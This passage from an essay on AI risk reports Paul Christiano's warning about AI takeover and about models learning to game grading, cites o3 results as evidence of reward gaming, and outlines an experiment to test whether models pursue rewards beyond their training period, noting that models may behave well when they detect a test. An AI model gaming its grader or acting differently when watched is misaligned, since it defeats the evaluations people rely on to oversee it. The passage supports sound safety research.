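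Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The o3 results support the second concern. The three-year estimate is his judgement, and it also depends on how capable models become and whether they develop aims that outlast a task.

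Researchers could test for such aims by adapting Højmark and colleagues' method. One copy of a model would learn from documents that a forbidden action raises its score today, and another that the same action raises only a score it will receive in a month. If only the first copy takes the action, the model probably pursues its score only within the period that training covered, as Byrnes's critic would expect. If both copies take it, the model has learned to pursue something that its training never rewarded. A model that picks up signs of a test could behave well in both cases, so researchers would also have to examine its reasoning and internal activity.
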